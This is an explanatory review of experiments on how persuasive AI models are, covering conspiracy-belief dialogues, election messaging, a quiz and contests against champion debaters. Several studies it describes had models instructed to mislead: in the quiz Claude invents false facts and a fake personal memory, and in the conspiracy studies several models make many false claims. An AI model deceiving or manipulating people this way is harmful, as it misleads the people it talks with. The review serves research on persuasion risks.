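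A second experiment with 903 participants used GPT-5.2 and included a control group. The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated conversation did (9.7 to 16.5). Of the participants who started above 50, 23.1% ended below it, so Sutton's objection also applies to the newer model. A single tailored message had an effect of 10.3 points (6.9 to 13.7), an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect. The 2.8-point difference between the two formats was uncertain (−0.1 to 5.7) but close to the gain from conversation in the *Levers* study.

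The researchers conclude that people might be as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. On this view, AI has an advantage because few people know the evidence about the Kennedy assassination, chemtrails and election fraud equally well, and even fewer can recall it within seconds. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but did not test it, because nobody gave human persuaders the AI's evidence and time to use it. Doing so could separate the effect of knowledge from that of conversational skill.

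### Believing that the AI is a human expert

People might also defer to an AI because they consider it neutral or unusually well informed. *Just the Facts* offers some support for this. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the effect grew by 2.1 points with each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But people with low trust still moved by 10.7 points, so deference cannot explain most of the effect.

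Boissin and colleagues tested the role of the messenger more directly in a preregistered experiment with 955 people. Participants named a conspiracy theory or another belief with little evidence behind it. An AI wrote the replies in every conversation, but some participants believed they were talking to a human expert. The paper's first title was *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*. According to *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), the change in belief did not depend on whether people thought their partner was a machine or a person.

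This result agrees with the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues on policy messages, where labeling the author as an AI or a human made little difference. It makes it less likely that AI persuades better than people in comparisons only because participants know it is an AI. It does not show that a real expert would have been as persuasive, since the supposed expert still had a language model's knowledge and typing speed.

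### Conspiracy theories about recent attacks

If the AI relies on counterevidence that others have already collected, it should struggle with new events. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments took place within 11 days of the events and had 472 and 1,042 participants, respectively, all with conspiratorial views. Only the Kirk experiment was preregistered.

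Half of the participants had at least five rounds of conversation with a Google Gemini model, meant to talk them out of their theory. A quarter discussed cats and dogs with the same model. The remaining quarter read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information about the attack and citations to news organizations. The fact sheet is a useful benchmark because it resembles what a news site might publish after an attack.

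The table gives the reductions in belief. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Belief and event | Dialogue against control, pp | Dialogue against fact sheet, pp (95% CI) | Fact sheet against control, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own theory, Trump | 6.95 | 5.60 (1.48 to 9.72) | 1.35 |
| Own theory, Kirk | 7.48 | 6.48 (3.43 to 9.52) | 1.00 |
| There was a cover-up or conspiracy, Trump | 6.96 | 3.20 (−0.04 to 6.44) | 3.76 |
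| There was a cover-up or conspiracy, Kirk | 7.46 | 5.92 (3.63 to 8.20) | 1.54 |

New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* quotes a claim by Cornell University that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. This follows from the first two rows, where the ratios are about five (6.95 to 1.35) and seven (7.48 to 1.00). But the fact sheet's effects are so small and uncertain that these ratios mean little. On the question about a cover-up of the Trump attack, the ratio is less than two. The dialogue reduced belief in participants' own theories by about 6 points more than the fact sheet did, which is a more dependable result.

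The fact sheet was the same for everyone and did not argue against any particular theory, which may explain why it did so much worse than the single tailored message in *Just the Facts*. Neither text allowed a reply, so relevance to a person's own reasons seems to matter more than the chance to reply, but the two texts came from different experiments with different models and subjects.

Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about the shooting the AI used less evidence than in dialogues about older theories. It more often told people to wait for reliable information, or asked what would count as evidence for their suspicion. So a moderate effect does not always require facts about the event. But pointing out that a theory lacks support is still reasoned argument, which the instruction in *Just the Facts* had also banned.

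Because the model lacked information about Kirk's murder, it wrongly claimed in 34 conversations about him, including 7 with eligible believers, that nobody had murdered him. The researchers kept these conversations in their main analysis, and excluding them did not substantially change the immediate effects.

More people quit during the debunking dialogues than in the other groups. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the dialogue about the attack, 3 left the unrelated conversation and none left the fact sheet. The researchers assumed that the people who quit had not changed their minds, so that the results would not cover only those who were willing to stay.

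The researchers also tested whether the dialogues made people more sceptical of later theories. Two months after the first experiment, a gunman was found on Trump's property. Participants who had discussed the earlier attack with the AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48, 95% CI 0.29 to 0.78). But the Kirk dialogues had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan (−0.5 points, −3.3 to 2.4). Those dialogues reduced belief in other popular theories by 3.3 points, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. The evidence for lasting scepticism is therefore much weaker than for the immediate effect.

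### AI can also increase conspiracy belief

In all these experiments, the AI argued for the side with better evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that gave it an advantage. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. Because participants started out unsure, both sides had similar room to change their opinions.

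| Model | Increase when arguing for the theory, pp | Decrease when arguing against it, pp | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, with an instruction to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

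The researchers measured these changes from before to after the conversation, without a control group. They relied instead on earlier experiments in which unrelated conversations had hardly changed belief.

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it, with or without its safeguards. This complicates the optimistic reading of the 2024 study, that people give up false beliefs when they see good evidence. People also respond to claims that merely look like good evidence, and they can rarely check them during a conversation. However, very large changes were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

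Models that made more false claims were not reliably more persuasive. About 41% of Claude's claims supporting the conspiracy theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude's estimated effect was larger. This is weak evidence on its own because the models differ in many other ways, but it fits the *Levers* finding that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

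Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but left it about as effective at debunking them. In nearly 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote a theory, it could still mislead people with true statements, for example by leaving out the context that made a suspicious fact harmless.

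GPT-5.2 needed no such instruction. It tried to promote the theory in about 21% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. The differences between companies' models in this experiment therefore came partly from whether the models would argue the side they were assigned. A comparison with human persuaders would also have to account for refusals, because a person who refuses to defend a false theory is not necessarily less persuasive than one who agrees.

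After the main conversations, the researchers had an AI correct the false claims participants had heard. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The AI gave the correction immediately and had information about which claims were false, whereas people who encounter a misleading chatbot elsewhere may never receive a correction.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what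 they say in a survey, although nobody in the experiment published a post.

### Dialogues about election candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) used conversations with an AI to change people's views of candidates. They ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In each experiment, the AI supported one of the two leading candidates.

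In the United States, Trump supporters who talked with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *Just the Facts* reports that the AI in the Canadian and Polish experiments became much less persuasive when it could not make factual claims.

These experiments also had no human persuaders. The researchers compared the American result with tests of political advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections and found that it was roughly four times as large. Those advertisements are a more demanding benchmark than messages by survey workers because campaign professionals made them. They also concern the same kind of outcome, support for a presidential candidate, in a country where most voters have firm opinions.

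One conversation with an AI moved people more than one advertisement typically does, and a gap that large is unlikely to come only from small differences between the studies. But the factor of four is much less certain than the two effects it is calculated from. The AI's effect was about two and a half times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States, so the candidates and the setting can matter almost as much as whether people saw an advertisement or had a conversation. The 3.9-point figure is also for Trump supporters, whereas an average for advertisements may include viewers who already agreed with them.

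A campaign's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it moves each one, so AI can have a larger effect per person and still be the worse tool. An advertisement takes half a minute and reaches people who never asked to see it, while a conversation takes several minutes and requires their cooperation. In a hypothetical case where an advertisement moves 100,000 viewers by 1 point each and a chatbot moves 5,000 users by 4 points each, the advertisement produces 100,000 points of total movement and the chatbot 20,000. The chatbot would need more than 25,000 users to have the larger total effect.

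The bigger problem with using advertisements to compare AI with people is that voters can't have a conversation with an advertisement. A six-minute conversation with a volunteer about the same candidate would be a closer comparison, and might also have a larger effect than a video. To find out how much of the AI's advantage over advertising comes from the AI and how much from the conversation, researchers would have to randomly assign voters to talk with a chatbot or a human campaigner during the same election.

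## Claude against paid human persuaders in a quiz

Unlike the experiments with conspiracy believers and voters, the one in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) included human persuaders, who were offered money for success. In February 2025, people took an online quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant tried to persuade them to choose right or wrong answers. A revised version of the paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), added a second model and a closer look at the persuaders' language.

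### How the quiz worked

The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned 354 of them to be persuaders. Of the other 888, who took the quiz, 354 had a human persuader, 354 had Claude, and 180 worked alone as a control group.

Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, drawn from three sets:

- **Trivia.** True-or-false statements, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.
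- **Illusion.** A choice between a real answer and an invented one, such as whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the "Oiticica".
- **Forecasting.** Events two weeks away, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher than on the day of the quiz.

For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They kept the same partner throughout, had two to three minutes per question, and learned the correct answers only after the last question.

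Human persuaders and Claude both saw the correct answer to each trivia and illusion question, so Claude's wide knowledge gave it less of an advantage than it would have in an open debate, though that knowledge could still help with supporting details. For forecasts, where nobody knew the answer, persuaders saw the trend of the previous two weeks. The researchers told Claude to write briefly and casually, with an occasional typo, and to lie where necessary.

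Each participant received £5 for about half an hour. A £10 bonus went to each of the 50 most persuasive human persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers with a partner, and the 25 most accurate without one. About one in seven human persuaders therefore tripled their pay.

### Following advice and being right

The main outcome was the compliance rate, the share of questions on which a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was arguing for. This is different from accuracy, the share of correct answers. One trivia item stated that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, which is true:

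| Persuader argues for | Quiz taker answers "true" | Quiz taker answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | Follows the persuader, correct | Resists the persuader, wrong |
| "False" | Resists the persuader, correct | Follows the persuader, wrong |

In one conversation, Claude had to argue for the answer "false". It swapped the two men's ships, claiming that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's, and said it remembered this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said the ship was the *Terrier* and claimed to have read Darwin's letters to the captain.

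A high compliance rate does not always mean much persuasion. Suppose 80% of people would answer a quiz question correctly on their own. If a truthful persuader raises that to 90%, the effect is 10 points. If a misleading persuader raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 40%, the effect is 20 points, even though the compliance rate is only 40%, compared with 90% for the truthful persuader.

Quiz takers followed Claude more often than they followed people, whichever answer it was arguing for:

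| Compliance rate | Claude | Human persuaders | Difference, pp (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |

The accuracy figures include the control group's, so they show how much each kind of persuader changed people's answers. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

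| Quiz takers | Correct answers | Change from control, pp (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, truthful | 82.4% | +12.2 (8.3 to 16.1) |
| Human, truthful | 78.0% | +7.8 (3.9 to 11.7) |
| Claude, misleading | 55.1% | −15.1 (−20.2 to −10.0) |
| Human, misleading | 62.4% | −7.8 (−12.9 to −2.7) |

The two tables do not match exactly because of the forecasting questions. For compliance, the researchers treated a continuation of the two-week trend as the right answer, while for accuracy they used the actual outcome. The trend continued on 14 of the 18 questions.

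Claude's lead in compliance was three times as large, in percentage points, for wrong answers as for right ones. This doesn't establish that AI is especially good at deception, because people followed truthful human persuaders 85% of the time, which left Claude little room to do better. Odds ratios are less sensitive to this ceiling. When Liu and colleagues analysed individual answers to the 42 questions of moderate difficulty, the odds of following Claude were 1.54 times the odds of following a person for right answers and 1.64 times for wrong ones.

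Claude's lead on right answers is less secure than its lead on wrong answers. The lead on right answers shrank to 2.7 points in the simpler comparison of average compliance rates, and was no longer significant (*P* = 0.11), when the 12 questions that over 90% of the control group got right were excluded. The lead on wrong answers stayed at almost 10 points.

### Accuracy, earnings and confidence over the whole quiz

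The researchers did not make earnings a separate outcome, but accuracy decided which quiz takers won a bonus. Per ten questions, a truthful Claude added about 1.2 correct answers and a misleading one removed about 1.5. Each quiz mixed the two at random, so the effects largely cancelled out. Averaging the truthful and misleading figures gives an accuracy of about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human persuader, compared with 70% for people alone. Earnings can't be used to compare people with and without a persuader, because the researchers awarded bonuses separately to the two groups (50 among 708 people with a persuader and 25 among 180 without). Among people with a persuader, those whose persuader happened to be truthful on most questions had a better chance of a bonus.

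Quiz takers who had a persuader were more confident in their answers than those who worked alone, but no more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 78.9 with Claude, 75.3 with a human persuader and 66.5 alone. Some of the extra confidence may be due to time rather than persuasion, because people working alone could move on after 20 seconds, while the others had to spend at least two minutes on each question.

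The control group also had no chat on an unrelated topic to compare with the persuaders' chats. If chatting by itself had made people more careful or more distracted, it would have shifted accuracy in the same direction whether the persuader was truthful or misleading. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when truthful and lowered it by 7.8 points when misleading, so there is no sign of such a shift.

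### Claude's lead shrank from question to question

On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with human persuaders. The gap then narrowed by about 1 point per question, which implies a gap of roughly 4 points by the tenth question. Compliance with human persuaders stayed about the same throughout.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers noticed that the AI was unreliable. Quiz takers received no feedback during the quiz, so they could catch a false claim only if they already knew the answer. For example, if Claude claims that Martin Luther's first name was Luther and that monastery records prove it, a quiz taker who knows it was Martin has good reason to doubt what Claude writes about the next question. A human persuader who just insists that the answer is "true" makes fewer claims that a quiz taker could recognize as false.

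Another possibility is that people gradually realized they were talking to a machine and therefore discounted its advice. At the end of the quiz, 91% of those who had chatted with Claude identified it as an AI, despite its typos. But of those who had chatted with a human and answered the question, 51% also thought their partner was an AI, so some of the people who were right about Claude may have been inclined to suspect a machine anyway. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, about three in four people recognized GPT-4 as an AI.

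The half who mistook their human partner for an AI provided a rough test of whether this belief reduces compliance. They did not differ significantly in compliance from those who knew their partner was human, and neither group became less compliant over time when the persuader argued for wrong answers. But the groups had only 161 and 157 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to about 4 points.

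Liu and colleagues therefore lean towards differences in how AI and people communicate as the explanation. A newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive features of phrasing or rhetoric in Claude's conversations and 3.1 in those of human persuaders. Repeated patterns could make a persuader easier to see through, but nobody has tested this by varying them in this quiz.

The decline may be specific to this task. A partner who argues for the wrong answer half the time gives people many chances to notice the errors. A campaign's chatbot would argue for the same side throughout, and might keep its influence longer if its claims were mostly true.

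### DeepSeek v3

The follow-up study used DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the 559 American participants, 374 chatted with the model and 185 took the quiz alone. The researchers kept the trivia and illusion questions but replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories.

On the questions that both studies asked, compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 67.2% with Claude (*P* = 0.011). DeepSeek also lost influence as the quiz went on, and 92% of quiz takers recognized it as an AI.

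The follow-up had no human persuaders. In the first study, participants followed human persuaders on 59.3% of the non-forecasting questions, about 3 points less often than participants in the follow-up followed DeepSeek. If compliance varied about as much with human persuaders as with the models, the 95% interval for that gap is roughly 0 to 7 points. The researchers also did not randomly assign participants between the two studies. The evidence that AI outperformed paid people in this quiz therefore comes almost entirely from Claude.

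### Whether expressed conviction explains the advantage

Claude's messages averaged 29 words and human messages 13. The first version of the paper emphasized that Claude also used longer sentences and harder words, and suggested that this style signalled expertise. A standard readability formula put Claude's messages at a US third-grade level and the human messages at a second-grade level, so the difference in difficulty was small in absolute terms.

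The revised version puts more weight on conviction. The researchers counted three kinds of words per 100 words of text:

- **Hedges** weaken a claim, as "maybe", "probably" and "I guess" do. People used them about 40% more often than the models.
- **Maximizers** express complete certainty, as "absolutely", "totally" and "completely" do. The models used substantially more of them.
- **Boosters** strengthen a claim less drastically, as "very" and "really" do. They showed no consistent pattern, partly because the list included words such as "so" and "right", which have many other uses.

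Earlier research had found that people tend to trust confident speakers. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the persuader's effect could operate through confident wording, was also consistent with the idea that expressing conviction made the AI more persuasive. This is plausible in a quiz, because someone who has no idea who first swam the English Channel cannot judge the argument and may go by how certain the persuader sounds.

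But the researchers did not randomly assign levels of certainty. Claude also wrote more, invented more detailed evidence and never had to stop and think of something to say, and a mediation analysis can mistake the effects of these differences for effects of the wording. An experiment could test this by telling half of the Claude persuaders to write "probably" where they would have written "definitely", with everything else unchanged. The explanation also does not seem to hold for stronger opponents, because Hackenburg and colleagues later found that markers of conviction did not account for AI's advantage over expert persuaders.

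### Paid persuaders without training

The human debaters who faced GPT-4 earned the same whether or not they persuaded anyone, so a critic could say they had not tried. The quiz weakens that objection because its persuaders could earn a bonus. But a one in seven chance of £10 is worth only about £1.40 on average, and every persuader was offered the bonus, so the study cannot show whether the money made people more persuasive.

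Paying people also cannot make them skilled persuaders at short notice. The persuaders were laypeople who had three minutes to read a question, think of an argument or a lie, and type it. Trained negotiators or salespeople might have done better. But the human average comes from 354 people, so a few unusually good or bad persuaders could hardly have distorted it, and it is a good estimate of what ordinary online workers achieve in this task.

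### Why a quiz answer is not a political opinion

The design's main strength is that the quiz questions have correct answers. In most experiments on political issues, researchers can measure whether an opinion changed but not whether the person became better informed. Here they could measure the benefit of truthful persuasion and the harm of misleading persuasion, and compare Claude with human persuaders on both. The experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories also compared truthful and misleading persuasion, but without human persuaders.

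The same feature makes quiz takers easier to persuade. They wanted the right answer because it could earn them money, and most had no reason to prefer one answer over the other. Liu and colleagues point out that changing one's mind in the quiz had few social consequences. Someone who changes sides on abortion, by contrast, may have to explain it to their family. The researchers also measured answers only immediately, so they cannot tell how many people still believed a week later that Darwin's ship was called the *Terrier*.

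A quiz also turns small changes in belief into large changes in the result. A person who thinks a statement is 55% likely to be true answers "true". If a persuader lowers that to 45%, the answer changes to "false", and the persuader has fully succeeded on that question. On the opinion scales used elsewhere, the same change would count as 10 points out of 100. Claude's 7.6-point lead in compliance therefore cannot be compared with a 7.6-point lead in opinion change.

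The forecasting questions come closest to political judgement, since nobody knew the answer and persuaders had to argue from a trend. Claude's lead seems to have been smaller on these questions. Leaving them out raised its lead from 3.5 to 4.3 points for right answers and from 10.3 to 11.8 points for wrong ones.

Unlike forecasts, many political disagreements have no outcome that will settle who was right, because they are partly about what people value. For example, a voter can accept a persuader's figure for what a tax cut would cost and still want the tax cut.

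## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The human persuaders in the GPT-4 debates and the quiz were ordinary online workers, so skilled people might have done better. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. They compared leading models from several companies with champion debaters, professional canvassers and the best performers in a persuasion tournament. They offered these human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

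The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funded the work. Five of the paper's eight authors are affiliated with AISI, and its engineers helped build the experiment. It had also helped run the *Levers* study, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. AISI doesn't sell models, so it has no commercial reason to want a particular result. But its rules prevent the researchers from sharing most of the transcripts, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Outsiders can reanalyse the ratings and other measurements but can read only 24 example conversations.

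### How the conversations worked

The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. Each position included a drawback, such as that the state pension age should be higher even if that kept more people with demanding jobs at work into their late 60s. Persuadees from Prolific answered three questions about one position, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. A website then randomly assigned each persuadee to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral subject. The human persuaders took part live.

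The two sides took turns writing, for at most ten turns, and the persuadee could stop after the second. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person. They also did not ask persuadees to guess, because many took part several times and the question might have made them suspicious in later conversations.

The AI persuaders were ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every experiment used all six. They were told to persuade with facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the *Levers* study. The main results are averages across models. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, so a campaign that used only that model could expect a larger effect than the average.

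### The human persuaders

The table shows what each group received. The canvassers' row describes the third experiment.

| Group | People | Pay per hour | Bonuses | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | Prizes of £250 to £1,000 for the top four, about £8 per conversation for everyone | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations |
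| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the 56 | £30 | Same prizes, about £10 per conversation | All of the above, the first experiment, and about 8 hours of coaching |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Same prizes | 7 days' notice |

The random laypeople were a sample of Prolific workers chosen to resemble the British population. Including them allows comparison with earlier experiments that used lay persuaders.

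The researchers selected the laypeople through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and 9,475 conversations. After each round, they kept the people with the highest estimated persuasiveness, and they invited roughly the top tenth to the experiment. Some people do well in a tournament by luck, so the selected group's tournament scores would have exaggerated its skill. To avoid this, the researchers measured the group again in new conversations.

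All the elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and 11 continental champions, and on average they had competed for almost nine years. They voted on which policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and every other persuader, including the AI, then had to argue those positions.

The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effect relative to the AI's, so a debater as persuasive as the AI would have earned £15 each time. In the first experiment, the debaters earned about £159 each in bonuses on average. This incentive was much stronger than the one in the quiz, where persuaders had a one in seven chance of winning £10.

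The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the highest hourly pay but no bonus per conversation and no paid research time.

### AI's lead over each group

The AI was significantly more persuasive than every group:

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect, pp (95% CI) | AI's advantage, pp (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
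| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

AI's measured advantage depends on which people it is compared with. Its persuasive effect was almost three times that of random laypeople and about one and a half times that of elite debaters. The ratio between AI and the debaters was smaller than the ratio between the debaters and the laypeople, but the absolute gap was larger, at 4.6 points compared with 3.6.

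The human groups differed in pay and preparation as well as skill, so differences in their results can't be attributed to skill alone. The selected laypeople, for instance, had done a dozen practice conversations and could earn far more than the random laypeople. The canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople, although they had held thousands more conversations. Their experience was in talking to people, and much of it may help little when typing.

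Of the persuadees who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the human group. AI was more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its advantage was larger among people who agreed less at the start, at 8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 points for those three quarters of the way up. This may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to move.

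Between 3.5% and 5.0% of the persuadees in each experiment quit before giving a final answer. In the first two experiments, people with human partners quit more often, which could have biased the comparison. The researchers calculated Lee bounds, which show how large the difference would be if the extra people who quit were those most, or least, favourable to one side. AI was still more persuasive at the lower bound.

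### Whether any individual matched the AI

A few people could be much more persuasive than the human average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, which gave 318 estimates, including two for each coached debater. None was higher than the AI's average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, which was 4.0 points below the AI's average.

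Estimates for individual debaters are uncertain, since a debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the worked example at the start, an estimate from 18 conversations would have a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction. The researchers' main method allows for this by pulling each estimate towards the group's average. This makes extreme results less likely to appear by luck, but it would also make an exceptionally persuasive debater look more ordinary.

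They therefore repeated the analysis without this adjustment, and three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by chance alone. The three estimates are therefore weak evidence that anyone in the sample could beat the AI, although an exceptional persuader might exist outside it.

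### Coaching the debaters

The second experiment gave the debaters a chance to improve by studying the AI, as people have done in games such as Go after AI systems beat them. The 43 debaters who returned spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and ask what the AI would have written in their place.

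The debaters adopted some of the AI's habits. Their messages became about 10 words longer (19%), and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (54%). Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 point, but the increase was not statistically significant (95% CI −0.5 to 2.5).

The table may understate the effect of coaching, because its advantages of 4.6 and 4.1 points rest on different estimates of the AI's effect. Measured against the AI of the second experiment, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching (4.6 to 7.4) and 4.1 after it, so the debaters may have caught up a little. No group of debaters returned without coaching, so any improvement could also have come from practice, and the 13 who did not return may have differed from those who did. The coaching also lasted only a day, while these people had spent years learning to debate.

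### Replies at human length and speed

In the first experiment, the elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds each time. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and began to answer in less than a second. The most obvious difference between them was throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time.

The second experiment included a constrained AI that had to write about as much as a debater and take about as long. The website delayed its replies by around 92 seconds, varying the delay from message to message. Keeping the replies short was harder, because models only loosely follow instructions about length. The researchers set a goal of 51 words on average and changed each model's instructions daily to correct earlier errors:

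target for the remaining messages = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the desired average length, *M* is the average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words in the first half of the sample, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. This kept the replies to about 55 words on average, but individual replies could be much longer or shorter.

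With these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (difference of 0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). The interval rules out a lead of 2 points for either side, so the data support calling this a tie. The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one (2.8 to 5.5), which accounts for its entire lead over the coached debaters.

The tie was with coached debaters, the most persuasive human group in the study. Random laypeople had about half their effect, so an AI that writes no faster than a person would probably still be much more persuasive than most people. This comparison spans two experiments, but both used the same issues and the same kind of control group.

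Even with the limits, the constrained AI wrote more than the coached debaters, roughly 350 words per conversation compared with fewer than 300, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs 4.7. The unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. Its conversations averaged 6.5 turns, so the number of turns can't explain the difference between its effect and the constrained AI's.

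### Whether the number of claims explains the advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver. They have three kinds of evidence for this.

The first is how persuadees rated their partners. When the AI had to write short, slow replies, persuadees' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the AI more human-like. The constraint therefore seems to have affected information more than friendliness. But changing their minds may lead people to rate the arguments higher, so we can't tell from these ratings whether people were persuaded because they found the arguments strong or found them strong because they had been persuaded.

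The researchers also counted fact-checkable claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. In a logarithmic relationship, each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain in persuasion, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40.

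Finally, they used a statistical model to compare people and AI at the same number of claims. The remaining difference was about 1 point and not significant, whether or not the model included the constrained AI.

The correlation is striking, but it doesn't prove that more claims cause more persuasion. There are only 13 data points, and the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. Conditions with more claims also had longer messages, faster replies and often stronger models. A stronger model might both choose better arguments and mention more facts, in which case the arguments, rather than the facts, could be what changed people's minds. Total word count might fit the 13 points nearly as well, because longer texts contain more claims.

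The results for the constrained AI are stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned persuadees to it. They show that limiting the AI's length and speed made it less persuasive. But the limits reduced words, claims and speed all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

The number of claims also does not explain the tie well. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won by several points. The debaters may have chosen more relevant facts, or done something else well that the count does not capture.

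The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. If people changed their minds because they had become better informed, the number of accurate claims should have been at least as good a predictor. The result suggests that claims can persuade whether or not they are true, because people rarely check them during a chat. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so an AI can be very persuasive without being dishonest.

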